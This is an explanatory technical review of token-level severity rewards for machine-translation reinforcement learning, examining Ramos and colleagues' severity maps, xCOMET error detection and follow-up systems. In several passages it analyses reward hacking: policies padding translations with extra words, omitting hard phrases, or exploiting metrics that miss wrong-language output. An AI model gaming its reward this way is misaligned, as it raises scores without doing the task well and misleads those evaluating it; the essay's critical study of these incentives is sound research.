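Translation errors range from a misplaced comma to a wrong dose of medicine, so translators who evaluate machine translation record how severe each error is. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida et al., 2024) turns such severities into rewards. A detection model finds the errors in a translation and grades their severity, and a table called a severity map converts each grade into a reward for every word involved.

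In translation research, a "segment" is usually one source sentence and its translation, so a "segment-level" score is a single score for the whole sentence. It corresponds to a whole-response reward in RLHF.

### How translators mark errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme for marking errors in translations. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to machine translation. Professional translators read each sentence in the context of its document and highlight its errors, or the five worst if there are more than five. They give each error a category (such as mistranslation or grammar) and a severity. An error is major if it might mislead the reader, and minor if it is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. If a sentence is too garbled to separate the errors, they mark the whole sentence as a "non-translation".

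| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |

The penalties for a sentence add up to a score between 0 (perfect) and 25, which Freitag and colleagues average over several translators. They tried penalties from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings of translation systems with the ability to tell the systems apart. The original MQM guidelines suggest 10, plus 100 for a "critical" error, a level that Freitag and colleagues dropped as too subjective. These penalties were meant for ranking systems, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be the best rewards for training.

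The score ignores the length of an error. A mistranslated phrase of six words costs the same as a single mistranslated word.

### Earlier training on marked words

Training on marked words is older than RLHF for chat models. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted eBay users to highlight the good parts of a translation. They had no such data, so they simulated it by finding the longest stretch of text that a machine translation shared with a human one. Each word in that stretch got a weight $w_t$ of 1 and every other word got 0, and training maximized

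$$\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This resembles a policy gradient with $w_t$ in place of the advantage, except that the translations came from an earlier version of the model. On English-to-Spanish translation, the method scored 38.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Using one weight per sentence scored 36.2, and training on the translations without feedback scored 35.6.

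Petrushkov and colleagues also tested deliberately degraded feedback. Leaving out a quarter of the good words made almost no difference. When a quarter of the selected words were wrong, the score fell to 37.2, and when half were wrong, the feedback was useless.

In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, mostly translation students, marked wrong words in German translations of TED talks. Marking took about a fifth as long as correcting the translations. Training on about 1,000 marked sentences raised BLEU from 23.9 to 24.4 when correct words had a weight of 1 and wrong words 0, and to 24.6 when the weights were 0.5 and −0.5. Randomly chosen markings gave 24.1.

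However, BLEU was still 24.5 when Kreutzer and colleagues gave all words in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked. In this small experiment, knowing the location of the errors helped very little. The annotators also disagreed a lot about how much of a sentence to mark. Their agreement was 0.20, compared with 0.54 for corrections, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

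### How xCOMET finds and grades errors

Ramos and colleagues use xCOMET (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, *XCOMET*, 2023) to evaluate the policy's translations during training. xCOMET is an encoder with 3.5 or 10.7 billion parameters. It takes the translation along with the source sentence, a human reference translation, or both.

For each token in the translation, xCOMET outputs the probabilities of four labels: correct, minor, major and critical. If a reference is available, it does this once for each kind of input and averages the probabilities. It then joins neighboring error tokens into a span and gives the span the severity of its worst token. With $n$ as the number of spans of each severity, the score is

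$$\max\Big(0,\; \frac{25 - (n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}})}{25}\Big)$$

One major and one minor error give $(25-6)/25 = 0.76$. xCOMET also predicts sentence quality directly, and its final score is a weighted average in which the span-based score has a weight of two ninths.

Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET first on about a million translations with overall ratings and then on 176,000 with MQM annotations. Critical errors are rare in such data, so the team created artificial ones, for example by replacing a translation with an unrelated sentence or repeating a phrase up to ten times.

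### How often do detectors agree with translators?

When Guerreiro and colleagues tested the larger xCOMET in 2023, its marks overlapped with human marks by 0.28, where 1 means identical. GPT-4 reached 0.26. Newer language models do much better. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three experts mark errors in 600 translations from English to Russian. They used two of the experts as the standard and scored the third in the same way as the automatic detectors, with full credit for finding an error even if the boundaries differed. These figures follow from the recall and precision they report:

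| Detector | Found, per 100 expert-marked errors | Missed | Flags that match no expert mark | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET (larger version) | 18 | 82 | 32 | 34% |
| Third expert | 47 | 53 | 59 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 48 | 60 | 75% |
| Three language models combined | 60 | 40 | 71 | 82% |

With xCOMET as the reward model, most of the errors in these translations would receive no penalty, and nearly two thirds of the penalties would fall on text that the expert had accepted. The combined detector costs $1,720 per 10,000 translations, and GPT-5.4 alone costs $85. Error detection for a training run with 100,000 translations would therefore cost about $17,200 with the combined detector or $850 with GPT-5.4 alone.

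Some of the unmatched flags are probably real errors that the experts overlooked. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), translators who reviewed their own error marks added 30% to 41% more. Before any review, the overlap between two translators' marks was only 0.31 to 0.35. No detector can closely match marks this inconsistent, so a detector's low score partly reflects the quality of the marks.

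The results also vary by language. The combined detector agreed with the human marks better than a second annotator did for English–German, Chinese–English and Czech–German, but not for English–Italian or English–Chinese. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller xCOMET's overall score on the translations that people had rated best in seven language pairs. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.17, compared with 0.50 for a similar metric, MetricX-24. These two metrics and a third all failed to detect fluent text in the wrong language, such as Russian in place of Kazakh, a weakness that a policy could learn to exploit.

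Making a detector more thorough tends to produce more false alarms. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) got an 8-billion-parameter model to find nearly 70% of the wrong words in Chinese–English translations, but its F1 score of 33.8 implies that human annotators had marked only about 22% of the words it flagged. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) reports that missed and unmatched spans are much more common than wrong error types in dialectal Arabic, which suggests that locating errors is harder than classifying them.

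### From severities to token rewards

Ramos and colleagues turn the detected errors into a training signal in five steps:

1. The policy translates a sentence.
2. xCOMET marks the error spans and their severities.
3. The severity map gives each word in a span the reward for that severity, and every other word the reward for correct text.
4. Each token gets the reward of the word it belongs to.
5. PPO or REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, updates the policy token by token.

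The fourth step is necessary because xCOMET and the policy may split words into different tokens. Matching the marks to whole words in the plain text avoids the problem.

The following table shows two of the maps they tested. Their own map produced better translations than the MQM map.

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 |
| Ramos and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

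The −25 for critical errors matches only the non-translation penalty in Freitag and colleagues' scheme, and xCOMET's own formula penalizes a critical error by just 10.

Suppose the French sentence is "Le train pour Lyon part ce soir à huit heures", which means that the train to Lyon leaves at eight tonight. The policy translates it as "The train for Lyon leaves tomorrow morning at eight hours." The translation has ten words, with a major error in "tomorrow morning" and a minor one in "hours", which should be "o'clock".

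| Words | Severity | MQM map | Ramos and colleagues' map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train for Lyon leaves | correct | 5 × 0 = 0 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| tomorrow morning | major | 2 × (−5) = −10 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| at eight | correct | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| hours | minor | −1 | 4 |
| Total | | −11 | 64 |

### Long errors count more than once

A translator using MQM would deduct 6 points for this sentence, 5 for the wrong time of day and 1 for "hours". The map deducts 11 because it applies the major penalty to each of the two words in a single error. The total also depends on where the detector places the error's boundaries. If xCOMET marked only "tomorrow", the total would be −6, and if it marked "leaves tomorrow morning", it would be −16. Inconsistent boundaries therefore add noise even when the detector finds the right error.

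Copying a word's reward to all its tokens has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the policy's vocabulary splits "tomorrow" in two, the MQM total falls from −11 to −16. Rare words and long German compounds, which usually consist of several tokens, therefore count more than short common words. Ramos and colleagues describe their rewards as independent of tokenization, which is true of the reward on each token but not of the sum that PPO maximizes. Dividing an error's penalty equally among its tokens would solve both problems, although the policy gradient would then have the missing-credit bias of an even split.

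It is also doubtful whether every token in an error deserves blame. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024), one translation has "a blessing in disguise" where "a blessing in adversity" would be correct. If the tokens are "dis" and "guise", the mistake is "dis". After that, "guise" is the right way to finish the word. Zhang and colleagues train directly on existing MQM marks, without reinforcement learning, and use one loss for the whole span:

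$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} = -|w| \log\big(1 - p_{\text{span}}\big)$$

Here $w$ is the MQM penalty and $p_{\text{span}}$ is the product of the token probabilities. The model can reduce this loss by making "dis" less likely without changing the probability of "guise". A two-word error counts only once.

The problem is less serious in policy-gradient training. Suppose "dis" has a probability of 0.3 and "guise" has a probability of 0.99 after "dis". With equal penalties, a policy gradient gives a downward push of $1-p$ on each token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability), which is 0.7 for "dis" and only 0.01 for "guise". A loss of $-\log(1-p)$ on each token would instead give a push of $p$, so "guise" would get the larger push even though the mistake was choosing "dis". But when several continuations are plausible, as after "tomorrow" in the train example, a policy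 gradient can still give the second word of an error a sizable push.

### Paying for extra words

Under Ramos and colleagues' map, the flawed translation earns 64. A perfect eight-word translation, "The train for Lyon leaves at eight tonight", also earns 64, because the flawed one's two extra words make up for both errors. Every additional word increases the reward, even one that xCOMET labels as a critical error.

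The positive numbers are harmless when translations have equal length, because subtracting 8 from each reward doesn't change their ranking. The map then becomes 0 for correct text, −4 for a minor error, −6 for a major one and −7 for a critical one. The penalty for a major error is only 1.5 times that for a minor one, compared with five times under the MQM map. These smaller gaps between severities could be an advantage if the detector is unreliable, because mislabelling a major error as minor changes a word's reward by 2 instead of 4, and mislabelling a critical error as major changes it by 1 instead of 20.

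A value model corrects for the positive rewards inside the sentence. Suppose each word is one token, and after "leaves" the value model expects five more correct words, worth 40. The policy writes "tomorrow", which earns 2, and the value model now expects four more correct words, worth 32. Without discounting, the one-token surprise is

$$\delta = 2 + 32 - 40 = -6$$

A correct word would have given $8 + 32 - 40 = 0$. The error therefore gets a negative advantage despite its positive reward.

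The value model doesn't remove the incentive to write more, though. Suppose the translation is complete, and the policy stops half the time and otherwise adds one needless word that xCOMET doesn't mark as an error. Stopping adds no reward and continuing adds 8, so an accurate value model predicts 4. The advantage is −4 for stopping and +4 for continuing. If xCOMET labeled the extra word as a critical error, the advantages would be −0.5 and +0.5, which still favors continuing.

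Ramos and colleagues write that PPO's clipping reduces length bias by keeping long sequences from accumulating too much reward. But clipping doesn't change the rewards or the sign of the advantage, so it can slow the drift toward longer translations but not stop it. The KL penalty opposes the drift directly, because the starting model usually stops when a translation is complete. If the starting model would continue only 1% of the time and the policy continues half the time, the penalty for an extra word is $\beta \ln 50 \approx 3.9\beta$. Even with the fairly high $\beta$ of 0.3 that Wu and colleagues used for question answering, this is about 1.2, much less than the 8 points for a correct word. Averaging the word rewards would remove the incentive to add words, since the flawed translation would then score 6.4 and the perfect one 8. Ramos and colleagues use a weighted average of this kind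 for one of their sentence-level baselines.

REINFORCE behaves differently. In the published formula, each token's update depends only on that token's own reward and not on the rewards after it:

$$\sum_t r_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

With an all-positive map, a sampled "tomorrow" becomes more probable, because its reward is 2 and there is no baseline to subtract. Over many samples, training still favors the correct alternatives, which get 8, but the updates are noisier than necessary. Whether the policy learns to write more depends on the end token. Training discourages stopping if that token gets no reward, but favors neither stopping nor continuing if it gets 8 like any correct word.

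### Missing words

The MQM map has the opposite weakness, because it can favor leaving words out. Suppose the policy omits the difficult phrase and writes "The train for Lyon leaves at eight." Every word is correct, so the total is 0, the same as for a perfect translation, although the reader no longer knows whether to come in the morning or the evening. If the policy had a 30% chance of getting a two-word phrase badly wrong, attempting it would lower the total by 3 points on average compared with skipping it. Ramos and colleagues' map happens to discourage omission, because the shorter sentence gets a total of 56 instead of 64.

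When a translation omits something, there are no words in it to penalize for the error. Freitag and colleagues let translators highlight the missing content in the source sentence instead. According to *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), annotators of grammar correction data mark missing text as a span of zero length. Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators could do neither and asked for a way to mark missing parts. xCOMET labels only the translation's tokens, so at best it can flag a word next to the omission.

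That word may not be where the error occurred, because languages order their phrases differently and the policy could still have added "tonight" after "leaves at eight". The omission becomes certain only when the translation ends, so the end token is the natural place for the penalty. Wu and colleagues reward completeness there for the same reason. In translation, xCOMET's direct score for the whole sentence could serve as this end-token reward, as long as it drops when content is missing.

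## Do severity-based rewards improve translation?

The word-by-word severity rewards of Ramos and colleagues raised almost every automatic score compared with one reward per translation. But professional translators saw an improvement on only one of two test sets, the one with longer texts. The gain also depended heavily on the severity map, because only one of the five maps they tried clearly beat ordinary supervised training.

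### Sentence rewards against token rewards

Ramos and colleagues trained three models released between 2022 and 2024: NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model from Meta; Tower, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Unbabel adapted for translation; and Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter general-purpose model from Google. They trained NLLB on either 242,000 English–French examples (IWSLT2017) or a pool of 42 million English–German examples (WMT18), and the two larger models on only the English–German data. Because Tower's earlier training had included the WMT18 test set, they also tested all three models on WMT24, a newer English–German test set.

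Each model first had supervised training on human translations. PPO then gave it either one reward per translation or one per word. A further comparison used contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a variant of DPO, on pairs that xCOMET, the error detector, had ranked. These are the WMT24 results on COMET22, a metric that predicts how people would rate a translation:

| Training | NLLB | Tower | Gemma |
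|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30 | 71.80 | 54.84 |
| Supervised | 65.20 | 72.18 | 69.86 |
| CPO | 64.70 | 70.65 | 69.22 |
| Sentence reward: xCOMET's overall score | 65.50 | 72.73 | 70.82 |
| Sentence reward: weighted average of severities | 65.40 | 72.41 | 70.39 |
| Token rewards from the severity map | 66.43 | 74.66 | 71.12 |

On this test, token rewards led on all six automatic metrics for all three models. On COMET22, their lead over the better sentence reward ranged from 0.3 points for Gemma to 1.9 for Tower. On the older test sets, NLLB gained 0.2 to 1.2 points over supervised training with token rewards and less than 0.1 with sentence rewards. The paper reports that token rewards beat sentence rewards on every neural metric there, but in its table the token-trained French–English model scored slightly lower on xCOMET (95.27 against 95.53), even though xCOMET had supplied the rewards.

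The last two rows of the table use the same error marks, so comparing them comes closest to testing whether it helps to put the reward where the error is. The difference is 2.3 points for Tower, 1.0 for NLLB and 0.7 for Gemma. Earlier rewards don't always help, though. With BLEU as the reward, Tower scored 72.22 when the reward was spread over the tokens and 72.26 when it was given once per sentence.

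Two details of the setup may have made sentence rewards perform worse. In the published formulas, PPO clips the probability ratio of the whole translation for sentence rewards but clips each token's ratio separately for token rewards. If each of 30 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the whole translation becomes 35% more probable, which exceeds the usual limit of 20%. The listed settings also include a discount factor of 0.99, although the formulas assume 1. With 0.99, a reward at the end of a translation reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of at most 0.37. Both details would hurt sentence rewards most on long texts, where token rewards did best.

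CPO scored below supervised training for all three models, so beating it is little evidence that a method would beat other methods that avoid reinforcement learning.

### Do gradual steps explain the best map?

Ramos and colleagues compared five severity maps by training NLLB on English–French:

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 | 45.44 |
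| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 | 45.68 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 | 41.47 |
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 | 46.58 |
| Reversed own | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 | 45.89 |
| Supervised training only | | | | | 86.01 | 45.63 |

The reversed maps still give correct text the highest reward. The researchers conclude that gradual changes in reward between severity levels help and that abrupt ones destabilize training.

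The reversed version of their own map counts against this explanation, because it has the same four sizes, each double the one before, yet did no better on COMET22 than supervised training. The binary map, which ignores severity, came within 0.1 points of both the MQM map and the reversed one. So the table doesn't show that grading errors by severity helps, either.

Unlike its reversed version, the winning map has only positive rewards, and its largest gap is between correct text and a minor error, where the reversed version has its smallest. But the reversed MQM map also has no negative rewards and has its largest gap between correct text and a minor error, and it did far worse than any other map, leaving the model below the 84.93 it scored before any training.

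The larger reward scale might explain that failure. The reversed MQM map gives each correct word a reward of 25 instead of 8, so the KL penalty restrains the policy less and an unnecessary extra word adds about three times as much reward. Comparing translation lengths would help check this, but the paper doesn't report them.

A cleaner experiment would change one property at a time. Subtracting 8 from every reward in the winning map would keep its gradual steps but stop rewarding extra words. Dividing the rewards in the MQM map by about 3.6 would give it the same range as the winning map while keeping its steep penalties. If the gain disappeared with the shifted map, the cause of the gain would be the positive rewards rather than the gradual steps.

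The ablation covers one model and one language pair, with no repeated runs reported. The best-scoring map's scores are also the main English–French results, which are probably a little too high if these scores guided the choice of map. With the standard MQM map, token rewards (85.97) scored no higher than sentence rewards (86.03 and 86.08).

The gain from token rewards also depended on the algorithm. With the best map, token rewards beat the better sentence reward by 1.1 points under PPO but only 0.1 under REINFORCE. This difference is consistent with the published REINFORCE formula having no baseline.

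### What the translators saw

For the first human evaluation, two professional translators rated 200 WMT18 sentences from 0 to 100. The translations came from versions of NLLB:

| Translation | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Supervised training | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence rewards | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token rewards | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

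Both kinds of reward improved on supervised training, but the translators did not rate token rewards above sentence rewards. The first translator rated them equal, and the second rated sentence rewards 1.5 points higher. On the full test set, token rewards had scored 1.1 points higher on COMET22, a lead about as large as in most of the other comparisons. A COMET22 lead of that size evidently doesn't guarantee a difference that translators notice.

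The second evaluation used Tower on WMT24, with 50 texts from each of four length ranges up to 1,000 characters. Tower averaged 82.6 when trained with token rewards, 2.3 points more than with sentence rewards. Token rewards did better in every length range, and the gap was larger on longer texts. The translators' scores agreed moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59.

This is the best evidence for token rewards, and it fits the theory that a single score is less informative about a long text. But the two evaluations also used different models, so length may not fully explain the different results. The 2.3-point lead also comes from a sample in which half the texts exceed 250 characters. The improvement would probably be smaller for a service that mostly translates short sentences.

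In the 2026 journal version, Ramos and colleagues added a test that used sentence rewards for inputs shorter than average and token rewards for the rest. With this mixture, Tower scored 73.20 on COMET22, compared with 72.41 for sentence rewards alone and 74.66 for token rewards alone. If token rewards helped only with long inputs, the mixture should have done about as well as token rewards alone. However, switching between two reward scales might itself have disrupted training.

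### The drop in chrF

chrF measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a human one. On the English–French data, it was 7.5 points lower after training with token rewards than after supervised training (60.1 against 67.6). In the opposite direction it was 6.5 points lower. Nearly every other metric rose.

In the preprint, Ramos and colleagues suggested that training had favored token-level features over character-level accuracy. In the journal version, they argue instead that the rewards favor meaning, so good translations can differ in wording from the reference. This happened with an English text that begins "I'm splurging on a new set of frames". The model trained with sentence rewards wrote in German that the speaker had bought new glasses, while the model trained with token rewards wrote that the speaker was treating themselves to new frames. The translators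 rated the second version 92 and the first 76, but the second had a lower chrF score.

That example comes from the English–German WMT24 test, where average chrF went up. Ramos and colleagues selected texts where chrF fell and xCOMET rose, and found that human ratings favored token rewards. In their five published examples, chrF fell by only 2 to 5 points. These results show that chrF can be wrong about single texts, but they don't explain an average fall of 7 points on other data.

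Different wording should also have lowered BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, but BLEU rose by about a point into French. The fall in chrF was nearly the same for all five severity maps, including those that hardly changed COMET22, and it also appeared under REINFORCE. It did not appear with token rewards based on BLEU. Such a uniform drop suggests a shared cause, perhaps a consistent change in the output or a difference in how the researchers calculated chrF for those runs. Reading a sample of the French translations would be a good first step toward finding the cause.

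### Test scores related to the reward

Three of the six metrics (xCOMET, COMET22 and CometKiwi) come from largely the same researchers and were trained on similar human ratings. A policy that exploits xCOMET's mistakes may therefore also get inflated scores on the other two.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied this problem in data filtering and in choosing among candidate translations. They found that using one metric for such choices also strongly distorts scores from related metrics. They didn't study reinforcement learning, but the WMT18 results look similar. CometKiwi scores were 2.3 points higher with token rewards than with sentence rewards, the largest lead on any metric in that test, but the translators saw no advantage.

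Token rewards also scored higher on BLEURT, a learned metric from Google that is more independent of the COMET family. For Tower on WMT24, the gain was 1.2 BLEURT points, and BLEU and chrF were higher too. Exploiting the COMET metrics is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain on that test.

Training on a metric is known to favor that metric. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a BLEU-based reward did not improve COMET scores the most, even though both metrics measure content quality. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects failures of MetricX, a competing learned metric, and reports that such failures led to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without translating better.

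### What xCOMET costs

xCOMET processed 764 tokens per second in the paper's measurements, compared with about 224,000 for BLEU. At that speed, scoring 100,000 translations of 40 tokens each would take about an hour and a half. Even the smaller version, which they used, has nearly three times as many parameters as NLLB, so for a small translation model the reward model needs more memory than the policy.

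Tower scored higher on COMET22 with token rewards from xCOMET (74.66) than with token rewards from BLEU (72.22), though COMET22 is one of the metrics that might favor xCOMET. xCOMET requires extra computation only during training, because the finished model translates without it.

### Training on human marks directly

Training with Annotations, the span-loss method of Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, needs no detector because professional translators had already marked the errors in the outputs of WMT systems. It lowers the probability of the marked spans and raises the probability of correct text before an error. It ignores correct text after an error, since a good translation would not have reached that point in the same way.

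On English–German and Chinese–English, the method scored higher on automatic metrics than supervised training on the better translations and DPO on pairs from the same data. This result supports the idea that error locations provide useful information, and it avoids the complications of PPO and of a severity map with positive rewards.

Human error annotations are more reliable than xCOMET's, but they cover a fixed set of translations from other systems. A model trained on them can learn to avoid errors it would never have made, while the errors it often makes may be missing from the data. xCOMET can annotate whatever the policy writes, including new kinds of errors that appear during training, but it misses many of them. The CPO result doesn't show which approach is better, because CPO was trained on preferences between whole translations, without error spans.

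### Translation systems since 2025

Google has used span rewards in a released translation system. The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and it cites the work of Ramos and colleagues as the model for its token-level rewards. After supervised training, reinforcement learning combined five sources of reward:

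- **MetricX** gives one quality score per translation.
- **AutoMQM** is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on translators' error marks. It marks error spans and their severities.
- **A naturalness judge** marks spans that a native speaker wouldn't write.
- **chrF** compares the translation with a reference.
- **A general reward model** covers other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

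Every token gets the advantage from the whole-translation rewards, plus its own advantage from the marked spans. The sum is normalized over the batch. The team used the standard MQM weights, the kind of map that gave no benefit in the English–French ablation. Normalization may be why these weights are less of a problem here. If it subtracts the batch average, as is usual, adding a constant to every token's span reward changes nothing, so it doesn't matter whether the map's values are positive or negative. The chrF reward also discourages a drop like the one on the English–French data.

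Translators marked errors in the output of the 27-billion-parameter model and of the original Gemma 3 for ten language pairs. The error score improved for seven pairs, falling from 4.7 to 3.1 for English–Marathi, for instance, and from 2.5 to 1.8 for English–Italian. It stayed about the same for the two pairs with German as the target. For Japanese–English, it rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the new model mistranslated more names. Averaged over the ten pairs, the error score fell by 9%.

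The MetricX results were more favorable than the human evaluation. The average error score fell by 24% over 55 language pairs, and by 27% for English–German, where the translators found no improvement. The two evaluations used different texts, but MetricX was also one of the rewards and helped select the training data, so its scores probably overstate the improvement.

TranslateGemma shows that span rewards can work as part of a large system. It doesn't show how much they contributed, because the report gives no results for the same system without them and doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised training before it.

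Other recent systems use only part of the idea or none of it. *Hy-MT2* (2026) describes a family of multilingual models trained with GRPO. A language model finds the errors in each translation and deducts points according to severity, but each translation gets a single reward. Repetitive or mixed-language output gets zero, and a length penalty discourages both truncated and padded translations. *PAMT* (2026) gives GRPO a reward for each step of the response and divides it equally among the step's tokens. This reward is higher if the step makes the reference translation easier to predict, and does not depend on error severity. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, rewards the whole translation using the average of BLEU and a version of chrF.

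None of these systems tests whether severity rewards work better when applied to the wrong words than when combined into one total for the whole translation. *Hy-MT2* would be convenient for this comparison because its judge already identifies the errors before turning them into a single score.
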